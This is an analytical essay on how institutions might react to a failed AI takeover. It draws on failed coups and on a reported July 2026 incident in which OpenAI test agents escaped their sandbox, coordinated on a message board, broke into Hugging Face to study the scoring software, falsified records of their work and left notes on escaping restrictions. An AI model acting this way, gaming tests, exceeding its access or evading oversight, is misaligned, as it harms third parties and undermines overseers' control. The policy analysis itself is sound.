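The August coup exposed the centre's weakness to the whole country at once. A failed AI takeover might similarly expose the weakness of the company that ran the system and the regulators who had allowed it. This is an inference, but published work supports the idea that such a weakness may exist. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that as people do less AI research themselves, they could lose the expertise to find and fix problems. It adds that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped write the paper, so a failed takeover might turn what insiders already suspected into common knowledge.

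But a failed attempt would give the public evidence that oversight is weak, because the overseers let it begin, and also evidence that it is strong, because they stopped it. Suppose people start out 80% confident that oversight is strong and believe the following:

| | Chance that an attempt begins in a given year | Chance that overseers stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong oversight | 1% | 90% |
| Weak oversight | 10% | 30% |

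The probability that oversight is strong and an attempt is made and stopped is 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.0072. For weak oversight, it is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.006. News of a stopped attempt should therefore lower people's confidence that oversight is strong from 80% to 0.0072/0.0132, or about 55%, even though the attempt failed. But if they thought attempts were equally likely under strong and weak oversight, the same news would raise their confidence to 92%.

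The reaction to a failed AI takeover would depend on whether people thought an attempt could happen to competent overseers too, and on who stopped it. If the company's own monitors caught the system in minutes, that would be evidence of strong oversight, but a customer noticing it by chance would not. In 1991 nobody could credit the Soviet central government's safeguards with defeating the coup, because the people in charge of those safeguards had led it.

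### Systems that people might have to switch off together

After the coup, suspicion spread from the plotters to their subordinates and then to officials who had only waited. After a failed AI takeover, suspicion could spread faster from one AI system to others, because a bank, a ministry and a laboratory may all run copies of the same model. A Soviet official could defend himself by pointing to what he had done on 19 August, but a copy's good record would prove much less, since the copy that attempted the takeover might also have had a good record until that day.

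The comparison with Soviet officials is an inference, but Gruetzemacher also thinks the response would probably jump from a single data centre to much wider restrictions. He reasons that an incident too large for one data centre would probably involve many systems working together or running in many places.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found that a narrower response might be hard to carry out. They ran an exercise four times, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all, 17 of them current or former US officials. The participants played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. In every run they wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but they didn't know which ones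 those were or whether the government could do it. A two-hour game can't show what a government would really do, but it does show that experienced people expect to lack this information.

Switching a system off is also harder when people need it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical means to stop a system and still find it very difficult to do so, because it has no workable alternative. Governments attacked by their own armies have faced a similar choice between removing people they needed and keeping people they distrusted. Mengistu arrested the commanders he no longer trusted, which left his army in the north without experienced leaders. Gorbachev kept ministers he had reason to distrust, and they launched the August coup against him.

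This problem would be most severe for the companies that build AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people giving only broad direction, and by August it did 26%. After a failed takeover, a company like this would have to investigate its own models, perhaps without the tools that write most of its code. After the KGB's chairman was arrested, Gorbachev could appoint Bakatin, a former interior minister, to run the agency. A government might find few people with comparable experience in AI, since participants in the RAND exercise noted that most of the expertise is in private companies.

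### Power for whoever stopped it

Yeltsin's resistance to the coup gave him the power to appoint ministers, close newspapers and take over the centre's property. A company, a security agency or a president that stopped an AI takeover could claim similar credit. This too is an inference. The closest published argument is Gruetzemacher's view that a recovery would be inadequate if it restored infrastructure but concentrated power. He does not work out who would gain that power.

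AI companies could gain power after a failed takeover, because governments would need their expertise. So could whichever official held emergency powers at the time. Laws can put a time limit on such powers, but the limit offers little protection unless another body is strong enough to enforce it. Yeltsin's decree of 19 August had a time limit, but when the Congress met, he kept the powers he had taken.

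The rescuer might also be another AI system. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers specialised AI tools that would find and remove a rogue system. He calls them speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too. Gruetzemacher thinks an effective tool would probably need as much freedom as the rogue system. The Provisional Government in Petrograd took a similar risk when it let the Bolsheviks' supporters have weapons to stop Kornilov, and it lost power to them two months later.

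### Harm from the attempt, the response and lost trust

A failed takeover could do harm in three ways, and past coups show that any of them can do the most damage. In Burundi, most of the damage came from the attempt itself, because the plotters murdered the president. In Ethiopia, much of it came from the response, when Mengistu purged his own army. In the Soviet Union, the state collapsed because people stopped expecting one another to obey it, even though the coup killed only three people in Moscow and no purge like Mengistu's followed.

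Lost trust of this kind is a second-order effect, the term Chin (2025) uses in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* for an unintended consequence of an earlier harm. Chin gives the example of political instability following mass unemployment and notes that research on AI risk often neglects such effects. Chin also counts severe disruption of the global social and political order as a catastrophe, as well as several million deaths.

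People could lose control in this way without any AI system gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that AI disruption alone can take this ability away. For example, a government might defeat a rogue AI system by switching off the software that routes food deliveries, causing shops to run out of food. The government would then have lost control of the food supply even though it controlled the AI.

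Different people can reduce the three harms at different times. Developers and security engineers can limit what an attempt destroys. A government can reduce the harm from its own response by preparing, years in advance, to do without the systems it may have to suspend. Trust depends partly on what happens afterwards, including whether the people who explain the incident are the same people who allowed it.

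### What an emergency shutdown would cost

Gruetzemacher sorts emergency responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they restrict.

| Class | What the authorities would restrict | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Small, though the attempt itself may do serious damage |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the internet, robots | Shocks to supply chains if the restrictions last for days |
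| 2 | Power and production over wide areas | Disrupted food, water and medical care, probably for billions of people |

Under his rule, the authorities should use a class of response only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the response would cause. He concedes that the boundaries between the classes are unclear.

The length of a shutdown matters as much as its breadth. When the problem is an accident, such as many systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash. Operators can reset these quickly, and governments could install them now with little political difficulty. After a deliberate attempt, however, the restrictions have to stay until investigators are confident that the threat is gone. That could take a long time, and the damage would grow in the meantime.

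Vermeer examines the most extreme measures with worldwide reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice. He concludes that shutting down the internet without preparation would cause "massive economic harm", because industry, finance, public safety and the armed forces all rely on it. He also considers exploding nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. He estimates that strong coverage of the contiguous United States alone would take 50 to 100 explosions, which other nuclear powers might mistake for the start of a war. He doubts that any of these measures would work reliably. He deliberately leaves out less damaging steps, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, so his paper provides little evidence about the harm a more ordinary shutdown would cause.

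Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimate that leaving 5–15% of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States unmet for three months would cause $2.26 trillion in damage. This gives some idea of the damage a Class 2 response might do. The figure does not apply to switching off AI models while the power stays on, which would cost far less in most places.

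These figures don't cover intermediate cases. The RAND participants asked for further analysis of how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society. A government that had to suspend one widely used model for a month would need such an estimate, and neither the blackout figure nor Vermeer's explosions would help much in making it.

Preparation could reduce the damage, however large it is. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know that people will still have food, medicine and power. He notes that researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe but that no state has acted on their findings. In the RAND exercise, participants in all four runs wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that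 resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

### A payments agency with one model

A hypothetical example illustrates the value of a fallback. A welfare agency must make 50,000 payments every working day and uses a single AI model to check and release them. After the same model is involved in a failed takeover elsewhere, the government orders the agency to stop using it for 20 working days.

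In one version, the agency has kept trained staff and older software that can handle 30,000 payments a day. In the other, it has let them go, and the few people left can handle 2,500 a day. When the model returns, it can process 60,000 payments a day, and the staff keep working until the backlog is gone.

| | With a manual fallback | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Payments made each day of the suspension | 30,000 | 2,500 |
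| Late payments after 20 days | 400,000 | 950,000 |
| Backlog cleared each day afterwards | 40,000 | 12,500 |
| Further working days needed to catch up | 10 | 76 |

The first agency is back to normal six weeks after the order, and in the meantime it can pay the neediest people first. The second takes more than four months, and during the suspension it pays only one claim in twenty.

The fallback also changes the decision to suspend. Suppose there has been no order, only a warning that the model may be compromised, and that a compromised model would ruin 5 million payments. If a ruined payment is as bad as a late one, the agency should suspend the model when the chance of compromise exceeds the number of payments that suspension would delay, divided by 5 million. This threshold is 8% with the fallback and 19% without it. If the warning puts the chance at 12%, an agency with the fallback switches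 the model off, while one without it leaves the model running. Gruetzemacher makes the same argument about leaders on a larger scale.

The second agency might still have a manual procedure in a binder. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) calls a fallback fictional if an organisation has abandoned the old process or let the skills for it fade, and recommends that firms test their fallbacks by using them. It also suggests building software so that one provider's model can replace another's. This would help the agency if officials distrusted only one model, but not if they distrusted all of them.

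### How much depends on AI now

Most organisations could probably manage a suspension of AI use today. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

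These figures measure use, not dependence. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot every day could stop tomorrow and lose only a little time, while a shop that uses no AI may rely on a bank or delivery firm that can't work without it. A better measure would be how long each organisation could keep going with its AI systems switched off, which the payments example is meant to show. Still, the survey figures make it unlikely that a general suspension in late 2026 would bring most American workplaces to a halt. The worst disruption would be in software and AI companies.

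### The conditions from past coups

The quickest collapses after failed coups had three things in common: the attackers were people the order depended on, a rival authority was ready to take over, and the order was already weak. AI meets the first condition in the leading AI companies and perhaps in parts of finance and software, but not yet in most of government, if public bodies are anything like the average employer. This could change within a few years, especially where agencies replace staff with AI and don't keep the old skills.

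The second condition is harder to meet. A defeated AI system wouldn't leave behind anything like Yeltsin's Russia, which had its own president and parliament. A company with the only systems still working might have great influence, but it would have no voters and would still need courts to enforce its contracts. Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged access to the most advanced systems could threaten existing institutions, and the RAND participants worried that foreign states would exploit the crisis. Either group could do serious harm without being able to govern the country.

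Whether a political order is already weak has little to do with AI. A government that can't pay its soldiers or enforce its laws might not survive a failed AI takeover, but other shocks, such as a bad harvest, might also bring it down. In a stable country, a failed takeover looks unlikely by this test to cause a Soviet-style collapse.

The arrangements for overseeing AI, which consist of company safety teams, outside evaluators and regulators, could however meet all three conditions: developers increasingly need AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, security agencies could take over the work, and many of the rules are new. A failed takeover could therefore destroy these arrangements without destroying the state. That wouldn't necessarily be a loss, since whatever replaced them might be stricter.

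### The case that a failed attempt would strengthen institutions

Many people who worry about AI expect a failed takeover to help by serving as a warning shot, an incident serious enough to show the danger but limited enough that people can still act on it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that an emergency may "unfortunately, be necessary" before governments worry enough to consider halting or restricting dangerous AI work. On this view, a failed attempt would end the argument about whether the danger was real and give regulators powers they could not get before. The escape of OpenAI's models from a test in July 2026 was a much smaller event, but it allows a first check of this expectation.

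The RAND exercise offers some support. Once participants learned that an uncontrolled AI was responsible, every group wanted to work with other countries, including China. But during the first half of the game, before they knew this, they disagreed about what to do. Those who suspected China favoured preparing for conflict with it, which would have made cooperation very difficult. Participants also disagreed about whether ordinary citizens should destroy dangerous machines, since some feared that they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. So a failed takeover might well unite people, but only if investigators could establish quickly and convincingly what had happened.

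Failed coups have strengthened governments before, but Spain's in 1981 strengthened democracy, while Turkey's in 2016 strengthened President Erdoğan. "Stronger institutions" could describe either result, and an AI emergency might give a leader the same opportunity to gain power that Erdoğan had.

The best reason to doubt the Soviet comparison is that an AI system holds no office. Yazov and Yanayev could give orders only because they were defence minister and vice-president, and their failure damaged those offices as well as the men. No soldier owes obedience to an AI model, and few officials would think its orders might be lawful. Unless people had helped the system, a failed takeover would leave no equivalent of the officers and Party secretaries who had waited to see who would win. A ministry could also replace a model far faster than Mengistu could train new generals, provided it trusted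 the replacement.

This difference makes guilt much less likely to spread through a whole government. It protects less well against disruption, because software doesn't check whether an instruction is lawful. If an agency has connected a model to its payment system, the bank will pay out on the agency's authority, no matter what produced the instruction. The agency's officials gave the model that authority when they connected it, and after a failed takeover they would have to explain why.

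## July to December 2026: what institutions did after OpenAI's models broke out of a test

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack software. Each agent, or running copy of a model, was supposed to have no access to the internet or the other agents. But hundreds of agents found a way to communicate, got online and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for anything that would help them pass the test.

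The agents were trying to get a passing score, not lasting control, so this was not an attempted AI takeover. Some began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group rather than to their own task. That is closer to what people fear, but these agents were still trying to beat a test.

The incident is still useful evidence about institutions. AI systems had acted against their operator's restrictions and tried to hide it, and people then had to decide whom to blame, what to switch off and who should do the checking. After a failed takeover, people would face the same decisions under far more pressure.

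### The signs OpenAI missed

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. More notes follow |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices this and the notes |
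| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a hacking test whose agents are using the service as a message board. On-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the service. Security staff find that agents have taken it over, and shut them out |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents get back online and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
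| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI system, without naming its owner |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's monitoring picks up suspicious activity in its own systems, and staff connect it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

By 5 July two groups of OpenAI staff had seen the message board, but the leaders of the security response still didn't know it existed. They treated the crash as an ordinary break-in, fixed the weaknesses they had found and let the tests start again. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to such alerts, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

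OpenAI also invited in two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack.

Most of the agents on the board had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so a task from this group was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task.

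Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked. Early reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but the agents had worked out within hours how to produce them. They wanted to understand the scoring because they believed the software would check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in did not help them.

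The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators assessed contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

### Weakness exposed in instalments

The August coup exposed the Soviet centre's weakness to the whole country within three days, whereas OpenAI's weakness became public over more than two months. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an AI system had carried out from start to finish. The public learned five days later that the system was OpenAI's, and learned about the June alert only in late August. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed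 aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

The most damaging fact was that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI before OpenAI knew its own models were involved. Fifteen state attorneys general stressed this in a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published. In its defence, OpenAI says it had good monitoring but had not turned it on for these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI has improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The defence is also not very reassuring, because it means that OpenAI watched its most dangerous tests less closely than its ordinary products.

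OpenAI was not abandoned as the Soviet centre had been after the coup. On the day of the New York Times report, it launched a range of new products, and Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

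One likely reason is that OpenAI's customers gain little by leaving just because their competitors have left, whereas Soviet officials were safer ignoring Moscow if others did too. Investors depend on one another more, since a company that can't raise money may fail, but they evidently still expected the others to stay.

### What OpenAI switched off

OpenAI quarantined the research model that had led the attack. It had never meant to release that model. It did not withdraw the released model GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents had also taken part and had copied some private test data to a public page. The company reported no effect on the availability of its products.

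OpenAI gave up more in research, where it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI attributes the stricter safeguards partly to the incident and partly to the abilities of its next model, Astra.

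Suspicion did spread to other companies. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into outside systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The disclosures did not lead to anything like the general suspension Gruetzemacher expects after a large incident, but this one was small by his standards, so it's a weak test of his prediction.

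The incident is better evidence of how hard it is to investigate AI without AI. Hugging Face first tried to study the attack with leading models, but their safeguards blocked requests involving malicious software. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company switched to GLM, a Chinese model. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run the models. After a real takeover attempt, investigators might have to do the same work with models they had reason to distrust.

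### Who gained authority

Nobody in 2026 gained the kind of credit Yeltsin did in 1991. Hugging Face had the best claim to have caught the agents, but it was a private company with no power over OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta were reporting break-outs of their own, so they could hardly present themselves as safer supervisors.

Outside evaluators gained influence, but only on OpenAI's terms. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could study, excluded its own response to the incident from their scope and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also asked them back twice and gave them more data to fill gaps they had pointed out, which a company interested only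 in appearances might not have done.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data. METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the data to see which parts caused the behaviour, but no company has to agree to either request.

The states used powers they already had. On 3 August the fifteen attorneys general wrote to Altman, asking OpenAI to keep its records, protect whistleblowers and stop such tests until it could show that it had them under control. All fifteen were Republicans, according to *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026). On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to find out whether the company had broken the state's consumer-protection laws.

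One of the subpoena's sixteen requests is for the name of everyone at OpenAI who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test, as The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* pointed out. Three weeks earlier, Alabama had signed the letter demanding protection for whistleblowers. The names would help the state's lawyers find witnesses, but employees might hesitate to raise a concern if they know it could end up in a state investigation.

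Senators from both parties wrote to OpenAI with questions in September, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after staff detected the behaviour, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026). On 30 September he chaired a hearing on rogue AI. Altman declined to appear, but METR's president, Chris Painter, and the head of Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn, testified. The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI in California for an order barring its agents from other people's computers. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026).

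The White House left authority with the companies. On 29 September President Donald Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord under which each company developing advanced models should have four layers of control:

- controls on its models during training and use, including against unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
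- an independent committee of the company's board

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal requirements. Basu describes it as Washington's response to a series of AI safety failures, and Mascellino connects its wording on hacking to the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The July incident therefore counts as one of its causes.

Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials met AI companies on 4 August to discuss voluntary government reviews of new models. The review scheme was not a response to the breakout, because Trump had ordered it on 3 June. It would probably have missed the model that led the attack. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, writes that the government encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, and OpenAI never planned to release this one. The September accord goes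 further because its controls also apply during training.

### The October dismissals and the November delay

On 9 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in what looks like a consequence of the incident. It cited a "breach of trust" and, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how they had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

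The dismissals came nine days after the president of METR, which had investigated the July incident, testified about it. The reasons the two sides gave for the dismissals concern the handling of information and contact with an evaluator, not the break-out itself. The dispute still bears on how much outside evaluators can learn, because they rely on employees willing to talk to them. In their letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising concerns.

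Anthropic's delay is easier to exclude. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. The timing alone isn't enough reason to disbelieve him, though a chief executive may prefer to present a delay as foresight.

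### Why this incident drew attention

In a similar episode on 26 May, OpenAI's agents in training found six leaked passwords for Hugging Face accounts and used them to create a page on its site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack, and first described it in detail in its August report. The attorneys general also cited press reports of an agent that had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions.

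The reaction may have been different because nobody had seen an attack like July's before. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls it "the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack". Axios noted that in earlier attacks people had used AI for separate jobs, such as writing code or phishing emails.

The July attack probably drew more attention than the May one partly because it was publicly documented. In July the agents broke into a company that noticed, had its own reasons to tell its users, and published what it knew before OpenAI had worked out what was going on. No victim came forward in May. The July attack was also more severe, since the agents in May used accounts and did not break into servers, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of publicity from that of severity. But even a more serious attack would have drawn no attention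 if nobody had disclosed it. Senator Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, worried at the hearing that many incidents may never become public.

Timing probably helped too. Hawley supported his inquiry with recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence (Kapko 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*), and the breach gave a senator who wanted to act on those warnings an example.

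OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and Hobbhahn told the senators that recent incidents "are our warning shots". People disagreed about what the warning was. The attorneys general saw a careless company, which calls for investigations and penalties. Hawley took a similar view at the hearing, asking why AI developers shouldn't simply pay for the damage they cause. OpenAI saw a danger from powerful models in general, including ones that anyone can download, which calls for action by the whole industry. Its own tests also support a more reassuring interpretation. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal safeguards and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the hacking test more than a hundredfold.

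The participants in the RAND exercise had united because they knew an uncontrolled AI was to blame, but the senators still disagreed about China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, feared that China would pull ahead if the United States slowed down. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that controls its internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked.

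Even people who have seen a danger may not act on it. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI would still have lost little by stopping the test. Staff investigated the alert, found the message board and let the test continue.
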